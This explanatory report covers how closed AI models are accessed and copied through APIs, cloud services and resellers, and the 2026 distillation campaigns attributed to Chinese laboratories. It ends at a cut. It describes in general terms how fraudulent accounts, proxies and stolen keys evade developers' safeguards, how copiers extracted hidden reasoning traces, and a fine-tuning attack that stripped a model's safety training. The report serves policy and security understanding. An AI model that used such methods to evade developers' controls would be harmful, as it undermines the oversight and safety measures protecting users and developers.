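# How Closed AI Models Leak Capability Through APIs, Cloud Services and Tools, and Which Country's Law Applies

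## How companies control access to closed models

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps the weights private and lets others use it only by sending requests. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer. Three American companies, OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), sell access to their strongest systems this way. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the difference as one of dependence, because a remote customer needs the developer for every answer, while someone who has downloaded a model can run and alter it with no further contact.

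Users of a closed model depend on its developer for access, so the developer can choose its customers. Developers refuse service to some countries, check who their customers are, screen requests for dangerous content and reserve certain models for a short list of approved users. People the developer did not intend to serve still gain a closed model's abilities, which is called capability exposure. For example, some use the model through another person's account, and others train their own model on its answers. A request may also cross several borders on its way to a model, and governments have not settled which country's law governs it.

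### The path of a request

Software reaches a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests in a fixed format and returns answers. A request and its answer together are called an exchange. Each request includes a credential, usually an API key, which is a long secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use it, even if they stole it.

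In the simplest case a customer sends the request straight to the developer. The developer then has the account details, the payment record, the network address and the full text in both directions, and it can refuse the request, withhold the answer or close the account. Even this short route may leave the country. Anthropic uses several cloud companies to process requests and by default may route business customers' traffic to the US, Europe, Asia or Australia, according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*

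Many businesses reach the same models through a cloud platform they already pay for, and who can read their prompts and the model's answers then depends on the arrangement between the platform and the developer. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon does not pass this text to the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon keeps no text from exchanges with Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the top Claude models on general sale, it stores the text for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption, and its own staff may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a compulsory setting sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic itself. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*,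 Amazon may also question a customer whose traffic looks abusive and suspend the customer if it does not reply.

Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, lets the developer see much more of what customers do. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude models there, on either Microsoft's machines or its own. When a model runs on Microsoft's machines, text flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays in storage there for Anthropic to review, while screening scores, identifiers and billing records go to Anthropic's own systems. Microsoft processes the prompts for models that it hosts itself. A developer investigating a suspicious customer may therefore be able to read the conversations on one cloud but have to ask the platform for help on another.

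A reseller adds another party between the user and the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes documented channels from shadow APIs. Documented channels publish their route to the model and serve only authorised regions. Shadow APIs sell access under the reseller's own credentials, do not disclose their route and bypass regional limits. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai buys credit from a shadow API for Claude. The programmer's software sends a question to the reseller, which attaches its own key and forwards the question, from a server in a permitted country, to Anthropic or a cloud platform. The answer returns by the same route. The reseller can read, keep and sell everything that passes through, or send the question to a cheaper model instead, and the programmer cannot verify which model replied. Anthropic sees an account that appears to belong to someone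 else. It can close that account, but it has no direct way to single out one customer behind it.

When a model works as an agent, it carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, and its requests and answers form a loop. Software called a harness supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers, is one example. To open a file or run a command, the model includes an instruction for the harness in its answer. The harness executes the instruction, often on the user's own computer, and sends the result back as the next request. The model's developer may be able to read every instruction and result, but does not control the machines on which the actions take place.

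### The controls a user meets

Companies first restrict access by location. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists where the company offers its API. The list excludes China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, and OpenAI may block anyone who uses or offers the service outside the listed places. Anthropic includes a similar limit in its contracts, even when customers use its models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud confined customers and their users to supported countries and forbade them to use the service to train competing models without approval. The obvious way to check a user's location is by network address, but users can change the address by sending traffic through a server abroad.

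Companies also check customers' identities and payments. Under its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask a business for its registered name, address and official documents, and an individual for a physical government ID from a supported country, sometimes with a selfie. One person may verify only one account or organisation, which makes bulk registration harder. A customer that fails keeps whatever access it already had, so the check protects particular models and features more than the service as a whole. Anthropic verifies identity through an outside firm, Persona, and accepts IDs from most countries, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It can also require verification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The same document reports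 that resellers get past such checks with false identities, fake or stolen cards, and API keys stolen from legitimate companies.

Usage limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time, and the server returns an error for any request over the limit. Because the limit applies to each account separately, large operations get around it by opening more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with ordinary customers' requests.

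Classifiers are smaller models that screen the content of requests or answers. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that can block questions on hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Attempts to copy a model are harder to screen for, because each request is usually harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any analyst might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest copying. Only someone who can compare the accounts will notice the pattern.

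When a developer notices reselling, it bans the accounts involved. Resellers prepare for this by spreading their traffic across the developer's API and several cloud platforms, and by replacing each banned account with a new one. Anthropic has responded by tracing groups of accounts to the organisation behind them and acting against all the accounts together. This disrupts the reseller more, but the developer must first work out who the customer is.

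The strictest control is to release a model only to approved users. Anthropic does this with Mythos, a line of models it keeps off general sale. Forrester lists the first users of Mythos 5 as partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, the US government and approved biology researchers. On Foundry, Mythos customers must sign in through Microsoft's identity system instead of using an API key, and the system's tokens typically expire after about an hour. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the Trump administration's request, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). There is some evidence that restricting access works. By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed copying campaigns against its publicly available models to several Chinese laboratories, but had observed no attempt against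 Mythos 5 or its preview version. However, Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects. The restriction also leaves nearly everyone else, including paying customers, without the model.

### Anthropic's ownership rule and OpenAI's alternative

A Chinese company can get around a rule based on location by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, where OpenAI, for one, offers its API. Anthropic closed that route in its own terms on 4 September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not permit its products, wherever the organisation operates. The ban covers, for example, a business in which companies based in such places hold more than half the shares, whether themselves or through other firms. A Singapore firm owned by a Cayman Islands holding company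 that is itself owned by a Hangzhou firm is therefore barred. Majority ownership seems to be only one example of control, so a smaller stake with decisive voting rights might also count, but the announcement gives no method for judging that.

Anthropic's main reason was that the law in countries like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that this pressure reaches their subsidiaries abroad. It also said that such subsidiaries could use Claude to improve their parents' models. Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in China, so only the ownership test was new, though Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the change as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

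In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied their models to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to China's military. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) presented the sales as a gap in US export controls. OpenAI said that it lets Chinese-owned customers use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect copying, and that a company's origin is not the only factor in its decisions (InternetUA, *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google*, 2026). Google said its terms of use forbid copying, and conceded that geographic limits alone are easy to evade.

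Who is right depends on what a barred company does next. If it gives up, the ownership rule works. If it goes to a shadow API, it keeps using the model, but the developer can no longer identify it. The second outcome fits Gomes's general argument that restriction without a supervised alternative moves demand into channels with less oversight. His evidence comes mostly from chip smuggling and downloadable models, so it applies to APIs only by analogy.

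Alibaba's record is more direct evidence, and it suggests that neither policy reliably prevents copying. OpenAI gave Alibaba's subsidiary access, then cut off Alibaba-linked users in June 2026 because it suspected copying. Anthropic had barred the whole group, yet it attributes to Alibaba the largest copying campaign it has measured, carried out through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's policy at least let it monitor a declared customer, while Anthropic's rule was clear but, as the company admitted, difficult to enforce.

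### Use and copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale copying without the developer's permission.

A ban can interrupt unauthorised use, but it does not undo copying. When Anthropic closes the account behind a reseller, a person using Claude through it must find another route or do without, although any code already written or data already stolen remains. A copier stores the model's answers as training data and runs the student model trained on them on their own machines, so a later ban affects neither. The original model's classifiers and account checks stay on the developer's systems, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards against misuse do not transfer to the student.

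Some resellers save their ordinary customers' exchanges with a closed model and sell them to laboratories as training material. A programmer who only wanted coding help may therefore unknowingly help a laboratory copy the model.

Keeping the weights secret guards against theft of the model itself, which would give the thief an exact replica, but it does not prevent unauthorised use or copying through the model's answers. An unauthorised user does not need the weights, because the developer's servers run the model and return the answers. A copier does not need them either, because it can train another model on those answers. The developer can make the answers less useful for training, for instance by hiding the reasoning behind them, but it cannot withhold them altogether because they are what it sells.

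Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it will behave as its developer trained it to. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid customisation service to undermine the safety training of the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. This took as few as ten examples and cost less than $0.20.

### Identity, visibility and legal reach

These controls have three weak points, and the first is identity. The developer deals with accounts, and an account may belong to a reseller, a shell company or someone whose key has been stolen. Ownership is even harder to establish. On its verification page, Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, along with an ID from the person applying. The 2025 rule depends on who owns the organisation, which none of these details directly shows.

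Visibility is the developer's ability to see what customers do and keep a record of it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* defends storing exchanges for 30 days because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, instead want zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after responding.

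Legal reach is what anyone can do about a violator after finding one. A contract binds the parties to it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK contract with Anthropic Ireland, and customers anywhere else contract with Anthropic's American company. The programmer in Shanghai has no contract with either company.

US export controls target particular entities and locations rather than the technology itself, so the sales to Singapore broke no American law, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The controls in force in June 2026 also did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. By then the US government had restricted access to a few of the newest models. For the rest, developers largely decided who could use their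 closed models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each set different limits.

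## The copying campaigns against Claude, 2025 to 2026

Most public figures on copying of closed models come from Anthropic. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in February 2026, wrote to US senators about Alibaba in June, and in September described campaigns by seven laboratories, including the original three. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories obtained Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, through resellers, or by buying transcripts of other people's conversations. Three US security agencies published their own accusations in September, which China's government rejects.

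### Three laboratories in February

In its February disclosure, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. It wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding and at using and coordinating tools. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

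Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, generated over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts. Its requests covered coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer.

DeepSeek generated only about 150,000 exchanges, but it used them differently, having Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a scorer rates each attempt. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. The number of exchanges is therefore only a rough measure of what a copier gained.

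### Seven laboratories in September

The September report covers campaigns that Anthropic detected after February. Most of them targeted Opus, the line of Claude models below Fable. The table gives Anthropic's published figures for each laboratory.

| Laboratory and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level "kernel" code, long tasks |
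| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' coding requests |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, cybersecurity skills, grading and cleaning of training data |
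| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| SenseTime | Not published | Not published | Not published | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not published | Not published | Not published | Exchanges passing through its own resale service |

The published volumes add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The totals cannot be used to rank the laboratories because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek averaged more than 850,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 a day over three months.

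In the largest campaign, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. It then turned the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. According to Anthropic, this material helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and help design new models.

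Anthropic had described part of this campaign in its June letter to the senators. It said operators linked to Alibaba generated over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The requests concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May or later, the September total includes at least 122 million more. Either Alibaba sharply increased its requests after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the spring traffic to it.

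Several laboratories wanted reasoning traces because a student model learns more from seeing how to reach an answer than from the answer alone. Anthropic hides or summarises these traces, so the copiers looked for ways to make Claude restate them. One laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since changed its interface to make extracting the traces harder.

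Zhipu's campaign provides some evidence that safeguards can deter a copier from using a particular model. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to get cybersecurity training data from Fable. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu gave up. Its employees copied from Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model instead, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

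### Customers who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer would send a question to Kimi, and Moonshot would forward it to Claude through a fraudulent account and return Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training.

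DeepSeek was more selective, looking for customers using its models through a coding harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relaying some of their requests to Opus. Programmers' requests are valuable to a copier because they contain real tasks, which it would otherwise have to invent. Relaying may also have given customers better answers than DeepSeek's own model could, although Anthropic does not suggest that as a motive.

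Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, but kept the conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect these conversations from developers abroad. The evidence is circumstantial, in that most of the copying began just as the extended trial was ending.

These practices exposed customers' data to Anthropic, an American company. One person, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed working passwords and internal code from several firms. A DeepSeek user handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.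 Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their data, but thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware.

SenseTime and MiniMax relied on the resale market. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created the service to collect users' exchanges with those models. This is plausible, but a reseller could also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere.

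### Why limits on each account do not stop copying

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person typing questions into a chatbot would not reach that rate, but a programmer running an agent might, because every file the agent opens and every command it runs adds an exchange.

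The other campaigns were even less conspicuous. Xiaomi's figures work out at about 13 exchanges per account per day. Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six, though the same accounts may also have carried other traffic. A per-account limit low enough to catch six requests a day would be unusable.

A lower limit would have made Alibaba's campaign more expensive without necessarily stopping it. If Anthropic had capped each account at 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate, and it had already used almost 25,000 in the spring. The cap would also have interrupted paying programmers partway through a morning's work.

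Banning accounts one at a time also does little, since each ban at the peak would have removed about 0.03% of the traffic. Anthropic therefore acts against whole networks, but when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because laboratories often share resellers. Anthropic therefore has to work out who sent each batch of requests as well as which accounts belong together.

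### How Anthropic identifies a laboratory

For the February disclosure, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and the servers that sent the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers there. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of requests with the company's published product plans. A match with named employees is stronger evidence than a match in timing, which could be a coincidence.

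Anthropic states its September attributions with high confidence but says less about how it reached them. The laboratories may have revealed themselves by using Claude for engineering work, since Anthropic could see from their requests what they were building. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write the software for copying and then launch and monitor the training runs.

Anthropic's totals could be too high or too low. Lawfare reports that the people who pay for proxy services that hide Chinese users' location include professors, students, developers and hobbyists. An Alibaba employee who bought access for help with ordinary code might look much like part of the copying campaign. The totals could be too low because Anthropic cannot count what it fails to detect, and it gives no volumes for transcripts that laboratories bought from others. Outsiders cannot check the figures because Anthropic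 has not published the account records behind them.

Anthropic also has interests in the matter, since it competes with these laboratories and has long supported US limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that copying strengthens the case for those limits because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that many commentators were unsympathetic. They pointed to Anthropic's own use of other people's work, including books from pirate libraries, over which it had settled with authors for $1.5 billion in September 2025. That history weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

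Other developers have reported similar activity. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and those of other American laboratories, including by new and disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic says that OpenAI had been raising the issue since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on such copying in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate records, so their agreement about DeepSeek is better evidence than either company's word alone, although both compete with DeepSeek.

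### The White House memo

The US government took up the accusations on 23 April 2026, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office. He accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts designed to defeat the models' restrictions, but he did not name any companies.

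In a passage quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but that their makers can release products that seem comparable at a fraction of the cost. He promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate their defences. The administration would also look for ways to hold foreign copiers accountable, according to ASIS International.

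The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to create a public list of copiers and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. At about the same time, the State Department sent its diplomats a cable asking them to raise the issue with other governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

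### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published the government's most detailed accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name abroad. Anthropic's September list includes all of these except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

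The agencies described copying as the core of these companies' development strategy. Since at least late 2024, they wrote, the six had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and can remove data that identifies the user. They also used resellers, known in China as transfer stations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. When a model's developer blocked one route, the companies' software could automatically switch to another.

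The advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had already published both details in its February disclosure, so the advisory does not independently confirm them. The agencies also list GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which goes beyond what Anthropic could have observed on its own systems.

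They made three recommendations to American developers:

- Detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, for example by looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that go straight to their maximum.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
- Share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, since each may see only part of a campaign.

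The proposal to alter answers is the most contentious. The agencies advised developers not to tell suspected copiers, who would then find a way around the change. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such mistakes seem likely, because an account in Alibaba's campaign could resemble a busy programmer's. Sharing intelligence would reduce them, but SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection competing companies would have.

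The agencies also wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the copying, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies listed twelve models that DeepSeek had allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after that, so they could not have helped train the original V3 or R1. These include Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, GPT-5, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September.

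DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. Claude 3.7 came out early enough to have contributed to the May update of R1. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 appeared after the period the agencies gave, so the updates do not explain the whole list. The agencies may have combined everything they believed DeepSeek had copied over a longer time and attributed it to DeepSeek's two best-known models.

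The mistake matters most for the agencies' argument about cost. DeepSeek had said that V3 cost $5.6 million to train, which led many people to think a leading model could be built cheaply. The agencies called the figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained by copying. For the original V3, however, that data could have come only from the few older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek may well have copied those, but the Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list don't support the agencies' argument.

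The list for Moonshot has smaller problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, so Moonshot could learn from it without getting around any access restrictions. The agencies also reported that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's September account of Moonshot names only Opus. These problems don't disprove the broader accusation, which separate reports from OpenAI and Anthropic support, but the model-by-model lists need checking before anyone relies on them.

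### The replies from China

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba had not responded to Reuters about Anthropic's letter in June, nor to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's AI industry research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind America's own progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of copying.

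China's government has answered more fully. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the White House memo's claims "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula. In July, after US officials threatened sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for copying to explain their quality, and that some already lead the world. However, speed is weak evidence against copying. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, a laboratory can start collecting answers from a new model within a day of its release.

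China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused the United States of a double standard, on the grounds that American companies also distil Chinese models. But many Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American company can often learn from their models without a false identity. The ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts or the relaying of customers' requests, the two practices Anthropic described that go beyond ordinary distillation.

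The ministry also objected to the restrictions that the copiers had evaded. In its view, American companies abuse their market position when their terms of use exclude whole countries, and the US government was using its security agencies to defend those terms. Proof that the accounts were fraudulent would not settle this dispute over who should have access to closed models. The ministry offered to discuss the matter in planned talks between the two governments, but promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies.

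## Kimi K3 and how much ability copying transfers

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of training it on data from Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model on general sale. Outsiders cannot check this directly because Moonshot has not given them access to its training data. They can still work out how much a model learns from another's answers, how long Fable 5 was available to copy, and whether K3's weaknesses look like those of a copy.

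### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more, and then picks one. Training adjusts the student model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to a target, and the loss measures how far they still are from it.

A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities uses this loss:

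`L(full) = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) · log q(v | cₜ)`

Here cₜ is the text before position t, and v stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn. The teacher assigns v probability p, and the student assigns it probability q. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match at every position.

A developer that can see only the teacher's text has just the token yₜ that the teacher picked at each position. The loss becomes:

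`L(text) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)`

This is the ordinary loss for training on any text, including text by people.

Suppose a sentence begins "Take the tablet with". The teacher gives "water" a probability of 70%, "food" 20% and "milk" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The student's loss is 0.89 if the copier can see the teacher's full probabilities. If the copier sees only text, the loss depends on which word the teacher wrote: 0.69 for "water", 1.20 for "food" and 1.61 for "milk". These losses also average 0.89 when weighted by how often the teacher writes each word. Training on text therefore gives the same result in the long run, but the copier needs many answers to learn what it could get from the full probabilities at once.

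MindStudio's *Did Moonshot's Kimi K3 Distill Claude or GPT?* calls the full probabilities "soft labels" and traces their use to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. A developer distilling its own model has these probabilities, but a rival using an API usually gets only the text. Even with the probabilities, the rival could not use them directly unless both models split text into the same tokens.

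### Why reasoning, grades and tool records are worth more

A student model can learn little from a final answer alone. If the teacher model solves a hard mathematics problem and returns only "42", the student trains on a token or two and can reduce its loss by memorising the answer. A 2,000-token reasoning trace gives it much more to learn from, including steps that also work on other problems. Сизов (2026) explains in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that copiers can use these traces to teach a smaller model general reasoning through supervised fine-tuning.

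A student model that only imitates good answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It gets that practice from reinforcement learning in which the teacher model grades its attempts. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a student trained this way can become better than its teacher at some tasks.

A record of tool use shows which file an agent opened, what command it ran, what error came back and what it tried next. Such records are scarce in public text because people publish finished code more often than the failed attempts that led to it. The developer trains the student to reproduce the instructions the teacher gave the computer, but not the computer's replies. The developer can also run the finished code from each record and discard the records whose code fails.

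Chinese researchers have published small-scale versions of these methods. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in which they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models.

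By February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems. A smaller model then learned to organise such teams. Reuters also found that companies had built software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the training material. The review shows that distillation has spread well beyond a few laboratories. However, the models in these papers are small or old by 2026 standards, so they cannot show how much copying contributed to K3.

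### What a million exchanges cost

Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose a copier makes a million requests, each with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000. The answers contain 2 billion tokens and cost $100,000. Assuming input tokens cost $10 per million, the prompts add $10,000. The total is $110,000, or 11 cents per exchange.

Agents are more expensive to copy because the harness resends much of the earlier conversation with each request. At 20,000 input tokens per exchange, the input would cost $200,000, for a total of $300,000, unless the developer discounted repeated text. Long reasoning traces also raise the cost. At 10,000 output tokens per exchange, the output alone would cost $500,000.

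Copiers who share premium subscriptions may pay much less than these list prices. The example also leaves out other costs, such as choosing the questions, removing bad answers and training the student. Even so, the answers are cheap for a company building a leading model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

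A large model first learns from trillions of tokens of general text, in a stage called pretraining, and 2 billion more would be a tiny addition. The agencies' total of "billions of tokens" for all six companies may be too low, since the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain about 300 billion output tokens if each exchange averaged 2,000. Either way, copied answers are likely to matter most after pretraining, when developers teach a model particular skills with smaller sets of carefully chosen examples.

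### Eighteen days with Fable 5

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's launch post. Fortune reported Moonshot's claim that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and substantially better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An independent ranking by Arena.AI put K3 first. It was also cheaper, at $15 per million output tokens. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months.

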